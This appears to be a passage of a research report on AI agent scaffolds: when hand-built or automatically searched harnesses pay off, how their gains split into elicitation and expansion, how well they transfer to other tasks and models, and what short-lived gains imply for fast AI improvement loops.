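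Martin (2025), who built an open-source research agent, gives the clearest account of a scaffold becoming a hindrance. In late 2024 he wrote a workflow in which one model call divided a request into report sections and several workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He avoided tool calling because models were still unreliable at it.

Within months, models had become good at tool calling, and developers were releasing many tools through MCP, a shared standard for connecting tools to models, but Martin's workflow could not use them. He switched to a team of agents that planned its own research, but each agent still wrote its own section, and the reports remained disjointed. They improved only when he moved all the writing into one final step. The case shows that an old assumption, here that sections can be written separately, can survive a rewrite. The final version scored 43.5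 on Deep Research Bench, in the top ten, but Martin gives no score for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Others have removed structure and reported good results. The company Browser Use deleted most of the ready-made functions in its web-browsing agent, leaving about 600 lines of code, according to davimperiald. When the agent later needed to upload a file and had no function for it, it wrote one. Vercel reduced a data-lookup agent to a single tool, the shell, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100% on a test of five queries, a gain of one query.

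Zmiev gives a longer history, in which OpenAI's o1 ended the need for worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-5.4 for plan modes, and Claude Opus 5.5 for workflows in which a cheap model consults an expensive one. He relies mostly on his own experience and gives no scores for these changes. The last change was partly about price, since he says Opus 5.5 made decisions similar to the expensive model's at a fraction of the cost. He exempts people who run small local models from his argument and accepts that many skills and guardrails still matter.

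Such cases show that structure can constrain a better model, but not that all structure eventually will. Some scaffolds help stronger models more than weaker ones, and training can't supply tools, private data or a record of what happened yesterday. The writer Chetan Conikee, quoted by davimperiald, makes a similar point, that weights are compiled from the past while an agent works in the present.

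### Whether scaffolds are the structure Sutton meant

Sutton objects to building people's ideas about how to solve a problem into AI systems. Some parts of a scaffold clearly do this, such as Martin's rule that every report needs parallel sections. A sandbox doesn't, because it contains no assumptions about how to do the task.

The bitter-lesson argument applies even less to search and repeated sampling. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 2% of attempts and a reliable test can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 18% of the time, and at least one of 100 will succeed 87% of the time. The scaffold is a short loop that improves as computation gets cheaper, without anyone rewriting it, so it counts as a general method by Sutton's standard.

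However, not every scaffold that uses search is the kind of general method Sutton favors. He wants people to build in only the methods for finding solutions and let those methods do the finding. A tree search with a hand-written rule for choosing the next script is only partly general, because the rule encodes a human theory of how to explore. In the ablation by Brilliantov and colleagues, a model that directed its own search in one long session won more medals than tree search with any of the hand-written rules they tried. Supporters of either approach could fairly cite Sutton, since both rely on search.

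Scaffolds can also be optimised automatically instead of written by hand. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), training changes only the scaffold's code, not the model or its tools, and starts from a bare program that contains no complete strategy. Each new version is accepted or rejected based on its results on a separate set of tasks, and the final test tasks stay hidden from the optimiser. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used automatic optimisation to raise a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. Sutton's objection to hand-built knowledge doesn't apply directly to these scaffolds because they come from search and learning, but they may still stop helping when the model changes.

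The argument is therefore most convincing for code that specifies how the model should reason about a task, in fields where success is easy to measure.

### What builders and researchers expect

Boris Cherny gave the best-known version of the case for waiting in The Light Cone's early 2026 interview *Inside Claude Code with Its Creator Boris Cherny*. He said that scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20% in some domain, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. A team can build the scaffold and rebuild it later, or wait for the next model and get the improvement without that work. His team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall, and he regards all scaffolding as technical debt, meaning code that will need more work later.

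The 10–20% is a loose estimate, and he named no benchmark for it. Measured gains vary much more than that, and some carry over well to the next model. His predictions about what will disappear have also been mixed. He told The Light Cone that a year earlier he would have predicted that the terminal, where Claude Code runs, would last only three more months, and that he had been wrong so far.

Cherny's team also uses scaffolds more than his slogan suggests. He wrote plan mode in about 30 minutes on a Sunday night, after seeing users ask Claude to plan without writing code, and released it the next morning. It adds roughly one sentence to the prompt. In the interview he said plan mode might be unnecessary within a month, but he was starting about 80% of his own sessions in it.

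Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, said in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* in June 2026 that scaffolds are often a couple of steps ahead of what models can do natively, and that models then absorb them. He expects that in 12 months models will have "digested a bunch of" today's agent scaffolds, and that building your own will no longer give you an advantage. He hedged this prediction with "perhaps" and said that outside tools, such as other search providers, would remain useful in some cases.

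His forecast uses a broad definition of "model". He said the word meant a set of weights two years ago but now covers the whole system around them, including hosted search, code execution and an agent scaffold. The forecast could therefore come true if Google and its rivals sell better scaffolds with their models. Outside developers could then delete code even if the weights hadn't changed and the model itself still needed as much scaffolding.

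Google is meanwhile building a shared scaffold, Antigravity, for Search, the Gemini app and other products. Kilpatrick guessed that about 80% of it is the same across products and that teams adapt the rest. Sequoia Capital asked him about his earlier prediction that everyone would be able to make video games with AI by the end of 2025. He said that it felt close, but he thought it still needed somebody who understands games and can put the right scaffolding together, more than it needed a better model.

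Richard Chien, who built the command-line agent for the Chinese model Kimi and formerly led that project, rejects the claim outright. He says that people who expect training to absorb the scaffold can't have built one. 高 (2026), in *「说 Harness 会被淘汰的，肯定没做过工程」，Kimi 前 CLI 负责人戳破了 AI 圈最大的误解*, gives his three reasons:

- A model learns to cooperate and use tools inside a scaffold, so the scaffold has to exist first.
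- More intelligence leads to more complex tools, as human intelligence led to law and the internet.
- Long business processes with many agents and changing state are a systems problem, and a single model that tries to remember everything will drop or confuse things.

He agrees that "patches" such as forced output formats, long instructions on using tools and rigid retry rules will disappear. At Kimi, his team found that a strong enough model could start its own subagents from the shell, so the special code for this became unnecessary. But the team then needed ways for agents to exchange messages and hand over tasks. He concludes that complexity moves from individual abilities to coordination, and that scaffolds get thicker as models improve.

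Chien's point that scaffolds come first is a good reason to build them, but absorption also starts with a scaffold, so the point doesn't show that any particular scaffold lasts. His comparison with human history is only an analogy. His point about shared state is stronger, since a fact that several agents need has to be stored somewhere. But better models may need less elaborate coordination than he expects. In the tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, letting three agents message each other lowered the medal rate. Chien also has a commercial interest, because he later founded Raft, which builds this kind of coordination software.

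Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. They think it less likely that future models will design whatever tools they need on the spot. They suspect that scaffolds complement spending on computation, and they expect companies to use more computing power to optimise scaffolds. They label much of this as speculation.

In their data, the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year through better algorithms, so a user would wait about two years for new models to match the 100-fold saving from the best scaffold changes. By the same arithmetic, a scaffold that halves the cost saves 3.6 months of waiting. The scaffold may stay useful for longer than that, because it could make the newer model cheaper too.

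### When a short-lived scaffold pays for itself

Even if a scaffold is certain to become useless, it may be worth building. A winter coat for a growing child is a sensible purchase, although it won't fit next year. The decision depends on what the gain is worth per month, how long it lasts, and what the scaffold costs to build and remove:

net value = (monthly value × months) − building cost − removal cost

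Suppose a company's agent attempts 2,000 tasks a month, and a person redoes each failed task at a cost of $30. A scaffold that costs $24,000 in engineering time raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, which is the lower end of Cherny's range if we read it as percentage points. The scaffold prevents 200 failures a month and saves $6,000.

Removing a scaffold requires testing whether it still helps. davimperiald estimates that testing one version of an agent costs about $702, for 100 tasks with three runs each, so testing the new model with and without the scaffold would cost about $1,404. Two days of an engineer's time at $800 a day would bring the total cost of removal to about $3,000.

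The table shows the net value for different lifetimes. The last column assumes that a coding agent does most of the work and cuts the building cost to $5,000.

| Life of the gain | Total savings | Net value, $24,000 to build | Net value, $5,000 to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $18,000 | −$9,000 | +$10,000 |
| 4 months | $24,000 | −$3,000 | +$16,000 |
| 6 months | $36,000 | +$9,000 | +$28,000 |
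| 9 months | $54,000 | +$27,000 | +$46,000 |
| 12 months | $72,000 | +$45,000 | +$64,000 |

The expensive version breaks even after 4.5 months and the cheap one after about six weeks. If the gain lasted only two months, as with Anthropic's context resets, the expensive version would lose $15,000 and the cheap one would still make $4,000. As AI makes software cheaper to write, short-lived scaffolds become easier to justify.

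The number of tasks matters just as much. A company with 200 tasks would save only $600 a month and need 45 months to recover the $27,000, so it should probably wait. A company with 200,000 tasks a month would recover it in less than two days. This may be why the Claude Code team keeps writing features that it expects to delete.

Nobody knows in advance how long the gain will last, but an average lifetime is enough for the calculation. If the gain is equally likely to last three months or twelve, the net value of the expensive version is equally likely to be −$9,000 or +$45,000, which gives an expected net value of $18,000.

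The table is also based on a gain that stays constant and then vanishes. If a new model instead arrives every three months and halves the gain, the savings are $18,000 in the first quarter, $9,000 in the second, $4,500 in the third and $2,250 in the fourth. The expensive version then breaks even after six months and is only $6,750 ahead after a year.

Waiting may also free the engineers for more valuable work. If they could earn the company a net $20,000 on another project, the scaffold has to last 7.8 months to be the better choice. This is Sutton's point about time, and it probably applies most strongly to a developer that could put the effort into training a better model instead, which most companies that use AI can't do.

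A scaffold that starts to hurt performance can wipe out its earlier savings if nobody notices. If it lowers the new model's success rate by two percentage points, it causes 40 extra failures and costs $1,200 a month. A 100-task test would probably show that a 10-point gain had disappeared, but it could easily miss a two-point loss. So when the test shows no benefit, deleting the scaffold is usually safer than keeping it.

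Martin follows OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung's rule of adding the structure that today's models need and removing it before it becomes a bottleneck. Raykar (2025) similarly advises developers to make the hand-built parts especially easy to remove. If the scaffold in the example were so entangled with the rest of the product that removing it cost $15,000 instead of $3,000, the expensive version would take 6.5 months to break even instead of 4.5.

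## Scaffolds written by AI systems: what improves and what transfers

Researchers have automated the whole cycle of improving a scaffold. An AI system diagnoses the scaffold's failures, rewrites it and tests the new version. If developers can repeat this cycle with little effort for every new model, each scaffold's short life matters less. But they still need to know what kind of gain the cycle produces, and how much of it remains when the scaffold runs on a model that the cycle never used.

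### How a scaffold search works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, rewrite the scaffold of another model whose weights stayed fixed. Each scaffold was a single Python file that controlled what the model saw in its prompt, what it retrieved and what it remembered. The search works like this:

1. The software runs a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks. It saves the code, scores and full logs of each one in a folder.
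2. The coding agent, called the proposer, looks through the folders with ordinary shell commands and tries to work out why earlier versions failed.
3. The proposer writes one or more new scaffolds.
4. The software checks that each new scaffold runs, tests it on the search tasks and saves the results in a new folder.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 scaffolds. The best ones then take a final test, usually on tasks that the proposer has never seen.

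If accuracy and prompt length both matter, "best" means that no other scaffold is better on both.

In a text classification experiment, the proposer wrote much better scaffolds when it could read the full logs of earlier runs. The median scaffold's accuracy was 50.0% with the logs, compared with 34.6% when the proposer saw only earlier code and scores, and 34.9% when it also saw written summaries of the runs. Unlike a score, a log may show why a scaffold failed, such as the model never receiving the one example it needed.

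The proposer also ran something like a controlled experiment. Early in a search on Terminal-Bench 2, it wrote two scaffolds that each combined a structural fix with the same prompt changes, and both did worse than their predecessors. It identified the shared prompt changes as the likely cause and tested the structural fixes without them. Rajasekaran also had to learn to change one thing at a time.

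The scaffold from that search scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built scaffolds the search started from. The lead amounts to one or two of the 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues also searched and tested on the same tasks, so the score is probably a little too high, although they checked the code for answers to specific tasks.

Two earlier systems worked in a similar way. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Every new agent went into an archive with its score, and GPT-4 read the archive before designing the next one. On ARC, a set of grid puzzles, the best agent combined ideas about feedback that had first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, though none of these ideas had immediately led to high scores.

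In that system, GPT-4 never changed the program that did the designing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead built a coding agent that edits its own code, so that a better programmer should also make better edits. The system keeps old versions in an archive and picks which one to modify next at random, in proportion to this weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

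Here α is a version's benchmark score, and n is the number of working versions already derived from it. A version that scores 50% and has four working descendants gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. It reached only 23.0% without the archive and 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits. One run took about two weeks.

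### Pass@k, elicitation and expansion

A score can rise because a model succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve (elicitation) or because it solves tasks it could not solve before (expansion). Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is mean accuracy.

To estimate pass@k, they run each task n times and count its successes, c. They then average this quantity over all tasks:

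1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, A and B, and a model attempts each four times. With the baseline scaffold, it solves A once and never solves B. At k = 2, the formula gives 1 − 3/6 = 50% for A and 0% for B, so the benchmark's pass@2 is their average, 25%. The table compares this baseline with two possible improvements.

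| Scaffold | Task A solved | Task B solved | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Pure elicitation | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pure expansion | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The elicitation scaffold looks twice as good as the expansion scaffold on a single attempt, but solves half as many tasks as the expansion scaffold when each gets four attempts. A customer who gets one answer is therefore better off with elicitation. Expansion is more useful to someone who can check many answers and keep the correct ones, or who collects successful runs to train or improve the next system.

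The boundary between the two depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task once in 200 tries has only a 27% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, so a task that appears newly solvable may be one the model could already solve, but only rarely.

### A small model's temporary lead

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, applied this test to scaffolds from the Meta-Harness search, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. They ran each chosen scaffold 64 or 128 times per task. For comparison, they ran the baseline scaffold with a larger model, or with the same model at a higher reasoning effort.

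One of the benchmarks was LawBench, in which the model reads a case description and names the criminal charges. The baseline scaffold puts some solved cases in the prompt, and the optimised one searches for relevant cases.

| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, baseline | 18.86% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised | 44.00% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, baseline | 27.95% | 60% |

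With a single attempt, the optimised scaffold put the 20-billion-parameter model 16.05 points ahead of a model six times its size. The lead disappeared by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the small model trailed by 4 points. The test has only 100 cases, so chance could explain the 4-point deficit, but not the loss of the whole lead.

Most of the improvement was elicitation. The optimised scaffold raised the small model's pass@1 by 25.14 points over the baseline, and 21.02 of those points came from 49 cases that the baseline had already solved at least once. Seven newly solved cases added 4.64 points, and four cases that the model no longer solved subtracted 0.52. The pattern was the same for the 120B model, where an optimised scaffold raised pass@1 from 27.95% to 38.66% while pass@64 fell from 60% to 59%.

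Kim and colleagues also ran tests on two interactive benchmarks, HotpotQA and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. They optimised a scaffold for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA and for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AppWorld. The table gives pass@128 on the tasks each benchmark labels as hard, with a range where two optimisation runs produced different scaffolds.

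| Benchmark | Baseline | Optimised scaffold | Stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 70.73% | 70.73–73.17% | 78.05% (Qwen3-32B) |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 82.54% | 88.89–92.06% | 92.06% (high effort) |

The HotpotQA percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so the better scaffold let the model solve at most one more. The AppWorld percentages are consistent with 63 tasks, and there the better scaffold expanded the set of tasks the model could solve by four to six. That scaffold matched the high-effort model but did not beat it.

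Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA search with more emphasis on hard questions. Pass@1 on those questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost level with the larger model's 59.51%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.17%. They also tested all 40 candidate scaffolds from one search, and every one scored below the larger model on hard questions at every number of attempts.

These results would look different under HotpotQA's official scoring, which requires an exact match. "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground", and the 32B model scored lower than the 8B model under this scoring. A scaffold could therefore gain points just by shortening answers. Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences, which removes most of this effect.

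### Why interaction makes a difference

On LawBench, a scaffold can choose and arrange solved cases, but the model can't look for anything else. In an interactive task, each action affects what the model sees next, so a better scaffold can lead the model to information it wouldn't have reached with the old one, however many times it tried.

One HotpotQA question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The baseline scaffold's first search finds the producer's name, George Litto, but its second search only restates the question. It never found the article about Litto in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searches for Litto instead. It found the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

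Interaction makes expansion possible but doesn't guarantee it, as the hard HotpotQA questions show. Higher limits did not help either. When Kim and colleagues raised them from two searches and four model calls to twelve of each, average pass@128 on the whole test went from 87.8% to 87.2%. In AppWorld, an agent can take up to 50 steps per attempt and sees the result of each one before it writes more code. That probably gives a scaffold more chances to change the outcome, although the experiment did not isolate this factor.

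The proposer's sources of information may matter too. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a search that draws on run logs, a handbook and outside research on agent design. On one benchmark, removing the logs and handbook lowered pass@1 by 7.0 points and pass@4 by 1.0. Removing the outside research lowered them by 5.5 and 5.0. The logs and handbook seem mainly to have made the agent more reliable, while the outside research seems to have also helped it solve more tasks. The differences in pass@4 are small, though, and may be partly luck.

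### Gains from correcting avoidable mistakes

Many of the gains from scaffold search come from stopping a model from spoiling its own work. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same search for three models in eight programming languages. Each search used 20 bug-fixing tasks, and the final test used another 50 held-out tasks per language. The table averages their results over the eight languages.

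| Model | Gain over the bare starting scaffold | Gain over mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +48.2 points | +18.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +19.0 points | +3.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.4 points | −1.3 points |

Haiku's large gains come mostly from correcting one mistake. Haiku often repaired a bug correctly and then added its own tests to the project's test files. The grader adds hidden tests to the same files, so the two sets of changes conflicted and the repair scored zero. In C++, the search added an instruction to leave test files alone, and the score on the search tasks rose from 10.0% to 62.5%.

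Across all the models and languages, the new scaffolds solved 256 test tasks that the models had failed with the starting scaffold. In 81% of those failures the models had edited test files, and in another 7% they had broken the build in some other way. GPT-5-mini was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent, but it rarely made these mistakes, so the search had little to correct. The gain depended more on how often a model made these mistakes than on its overall strength.

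Yang and colleagues found no recovered task where the scaffold enabled a repair that the model could not otherwise have made. This suggests that the scaffold elicited abilities the model already had. But they ran only three attempts per task, and their automatic checks covered only some kinds of mistake, so they can't rule out that the scaffold expanded what the model could do. Some of the gain also comes from knowledge about the grader. Developers on ordinary software projects would often welcome the extra tests.

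The test environment also contained a planted fact that an agent could learn only by running a test and reading the error message. The search missed it and produced general advice about checking one's work instead. The final score fell slightly, from 76.1% to 71.7%.

### Larger gains from new tools

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models as scaffold writers. DeepSeek V4 Flash did the tasks and scored 29.7 with a starting scaffold that offered little more than a shell. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best new scaffold, which raised the score on unseen tasks to 46.3. A combination of hand-built scaffolds, one for each type of task, scored 47.5.

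About 13 of the 16.6 points came from research questions, many of which require web browsing. The starting scaffold had no dedicated search tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching the web and reading pages. Office tasks, which need more specialised procedures, improved by only 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues don't report pass@k, but access to web pages should allow a model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

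The 16.6-point gain probably overstates what a developer should expect elsewhere. The researchers deliberately kept tasks whose scores depended on the quality of the scaffold, and they ran each search only once. Several searches also made their best changes early and harmful ones later.

Better scaffold writers generally produced larger gains, from 6.2 points for Gemma 4 31B to 16.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yang and colleagues saw almost no difference between writers when they improved a scaffold for the Go language. Their result rose from 18.5% to 34.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the writer and to 35.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their software had already sorted the failures by type, and the writer mostly had to add sensible rules, which is easier than writing a working set of web tools.

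The price of a search varied much more than the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's search cost over $500 in model calls, while GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for under $40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 for less than a dollar. These prices exclude the cost of running the candidate scaffolds, but they make repeating a search for each new model plausible.

### Transfer to other tasks

A scaffold can overfit to the tasks used in the search. Ding and colleagues traced more than half of the average gain in their experiments to benchmark-specific shortcuts. Kim and colleagues found a subtler case, in which their text classification scaffold's pass@64 was 6 to 11 points below the baseline on each of three new datasets.

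A likely explanation is in the scaffold's code, which uses a prompt that allows several answers, separated by semicolons, if a dataset has at least 30 short labels. That suits LawBench, where one case can involve several charges. Banking77, a set of messages from bank customers, also has many short labels, but each message has only one correct label. For one message, the model gave two labels, and its answer counted as wrong even though one of them was correct.

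Lee and colleagues' scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 69.6% for a prompt with 32 examples. On Banking77, though, it scored 82.7%, below the 86.0% for the plain examples.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that scaffolds from the Meta-Harness search fell below the baseline when they were moved between two secure-programming benchmarks. They scored 39.3% against a baseline of 42.9% on one, and 36.7% against 46.7% on the other. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 30 tasks, so the losses may amount to only one task on the first benchmark and three on the second. The paper's own method, which labels each change as general or benchmark-specific and transfers only the general ones, gained 14.2 and 23.3 points on the same two tests.

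Yang and colleagues moved scaffolds between five programming languages, always with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A scaffold from another language helped in 18 of 20 pairings and kept 63% of the native scaffold's gain on average. The worst failure was from JavaScript to TypeScript. JavaScript code needs no compiling, so its scaffold contained no instruction to check that the code compiles, and the model submitted TypeScript programs that didn't compile.

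### Transfer to other models of the same period

Two studies show that searching for a scaffold works with several models, but neither shows whether a scaffold found for one model helps another. Huang and colleagues describe their scaffolds as transferable across models, but in their experiment with several models they ran a new search for each one. When GLM-5.2 wrote the scaffolds, the gain was 15.3 points for a small Qwen model, 13.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 10.4 for GLM-5.2, which had the highest baseline. Yang and colleagues also ran a separate search for each of their three models.

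Three other studies did move finished scaffolds to other models. Zhang and colleagues moved the agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Lee and colleagues moved a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems before the model attempts olympiad mathematics. *TTHE* (2026) used a search with a DeepSeek model to develop a scaffold on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, and then ran that scaffold on two other models.

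| Benchmark | Model used in the search | New model | Baseline | With the moved scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | +10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | +1.3 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | +1.2 |
| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.0% | 31.7% | +8.7 |
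| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.8% | 30.4% | +1.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 34.9% | +6.3 |
| BIRD | DeepSeek | MiMo V2.5 | 32.0% | 56.0% | +24.0 |
| BIRD | DeepSeek | GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 68.0% | +32.0 |

All the gains are positive, but some are close to zero. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the search had raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The resulting scaffold raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point. Both already scored above 30.7% with the starting scaffold, so they probably didn't have the problems that the search had fixed for o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot gains are hard to reconcile with that claim.

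The mathematics scaffold transferred better. Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points over five "held-out" models, but they had used one of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the scaffold. The average gain for the other four is about 5 points. An ordinary keyword search of the same library of solved problems gained 3.4 points over the five models, so the scaffold found by automated search did only 1.3 points better than a standard tool. All four new models had lower baselines than GPT-OSS-20B, so the experiment can't show whether the scaffold would help a stronger model.

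The BIRD gains are the largest, but the new models answered the same questions that the search had used to develop the scaffold. The result is good evidence that the gains transfer between models on this small set of questions, but it doesn't show whether they transfer to new questions.

### Transfer to a successor

The important test of obsolescence is whether a scaffold still helps the next model in the same line. In one such test, the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The gain was 30.0 points with the older model and 40.5 with the newer one, a carry-over of 1.35. It also grew in log-odds, from 1.39 to 1.83.

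A weak baseline may explain why this scaffold appears to become more useful with a better model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor with the starting scaffold, whose editing tool could only overwrite whole files. The search added a tool that replaces one piece of text with another, the editing method that Anthropic's models learn in training. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing a limitation that a good simple scaffold would not have had. A version of SWE-agent with better tools had already reached 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evolved agent's 50.0% is only one percentage point higher, so by that comparison there is almost no gain to carry over.

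*StarHarness* reports a second case, a carry-over of 0.80 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on IT operations tasks. Each case covers a single step between neighbouring models. Lee and colleagues say that scaffolds from their search can be reused on "future, stronger" models, but they did not test a successor to any model used in the search.

Following one scaffold through several generations of models would take fairly little compute, because researchers would only have to run the frozen scaffold and a good simple baseline on each new model, without a new search. The code of the Darwin Gödel Machine is public, but SWE-bench Verified is now too easy for this purpose, so the test would need a harder benchmark. Repeated attempts at each task would also show which kind of gain lasts. Elicitation gains should shrink as new models become reliable on tasks that older ones solved only occasionally. Gains from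 access to new information should last longer, but nobody has yet tested this prediction across successive models.

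## What short-lived gains mean for fast improvement loops

Developers can improve an AI system by revising its scaffold, which takes hours or days, or by training a new model, which takes much longer. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading model takes about three months to train.

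An AI system that revised its own scaffold every three days would make 40 revisions in four months. If each revision made the next one easier, it might improve far faster than a system that had to wait for training.

### Why the fast loop may be shallow

The usual objection is that 40 revisions may achieve little overall. They don't change the model's weights, so the model limits how much they can improve results, and the next release may make them useless.

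Both halves of this objection are partly right. In one scaffold search on HotpotQA, none of the 40 candidates raised a small model to a larger one's level on hard questions. But new web tools let a model answer research questions it couldn't answer before, so the limit depends on what the scaffold can access as well as on the model's weights. Carry-over to the next release was about 0.17 for Codex's lead over a terminal-only scaffold, 0.80 for StarHarness and 1.35 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent. The fast loop's long-run value depends heavily on which of these figures is typical.

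### The carry-over model

A simple formula shows how much. Call the time from one model to its successor a generation, and let G(n) be the total scaffold gain in generation n. Developers add C points of new gain in each generation, and a fraction r of the old gain carries over:

G(n) = r × G(n − 1) + C

If r is below 1, the total eventually stops growing, because the points lost at each release equal the points added. Setting G(n) equal to G(n − 1) gives the level at which this happens:

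G = C / (1 − r)

The table shows the total gain when developers add 10 points per generation, starting from nothing.

| Generation | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| Final level | 10 | 20 | 100 | no limit |

Small differences in carry-over matter most when r is near 1. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 adds 10 points to the final level, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 80. High final levels also take a long time to reach. With four-month generations and r = 0.9, the total is only about two-thirds of the way to its final level after more than three years.

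If each generation still adds 10 points, the total levels off at 12 points with a carry-over of 0.17 and at 50 with 0.80. At 1.35, the total would grow faster and faster, because the old gains would grow at each release. Each carry-over figure comes from a single pair of models, so none of them is a forecast.

Once the total gain from scaffolds levels off, they improve every model by the same amount and no longer affect the pace of progress. Before that, they can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose models alone improve by 8 points per generation and r is 0.5. The combined score rises by 18 points in the first generation, 13 in the second and 10.5 in the third, and later increases shrink towards 8. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first increase would expect more than twice the long-run rate.

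### What the formula leaves out

A total gain of 100 points is impossible on most benchmarks because they have a maximum score. The formula makes more sense on a scale without a ceiling, such as log-odds or the length of the tasks a model can complete.

It also uses one carry-over for every part of the scaffold. Suppose half of each generation's 10 new points come from workarounds that the next model doesn't need (r = 0) and half from tools and data access that mostly keep their value (r = 0.9). Over many generations, the workarounds level off at 5 points and the tools and data access at 50, for a total of 55. Using the average carry-over of 0.45 would give only 18. The durable parts end up providing 50 of the 55 points, even if developers spend half their effort on the workarounds.

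C is unlikely to stay constant either. It may fall as developers run out of easy improvements, or rise as AI systems get better at writing scaffolds.

Finally, the formula counts a gain that moves into the model as a loss. Suppose a model scores 50% alone and 60% with its scaffold. Its successor learns from the scaffold's runs and scores 60% with or without the scaffold. The carry-over is zero, even though users still get 60%. A temporary scaffold gain can therefore have a permanent effect, and this can happen in at least three ways.

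### Successful runs as training data

The first is the one in this example, where a scaffold's successful runs help to train the next model. *Harness-Zero* and the mathematics experiment by Gai and colleagues show that one round of this training can transfer some or all of a scaffold's gain to the model, but neither shows that it keeps working over many generations.

How much a gain helps an improvement loop depends on the kind of gain. Kim and colleagues argue that even rare successes on tasks previously out of reach can be a starting point for further learning. But most of the gain in their experiments came from elicitation, which adds few such successes.

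### Faster research while the gain lasts

A scaffold can also help researchers build the next model sooner. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and spends the first month of each generation building a scaffold that makes research 20% faster. The team uses it for the remaining three months, so it gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 months of research. The next model makes the scaffold useless, but the discoveries from those 0.6 months remain. If the team rebuilds the scaffold for every model, it gains 5.4 months of research over three years (nine generations).

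This leaves out the time it takes to build the scaffold. A team that assigns a tenth of its researchers to it for the first month loses 0.1 months of research and comes out 0.5 months ahead, but a team that assigns everyone loses a full month and ends up 0.4 months behind. An AI system that built the same scaffold in three days would raise the gain to almost 0.8 months and free the researchers, so automation makes short-lived scaffolds more valuable for research.

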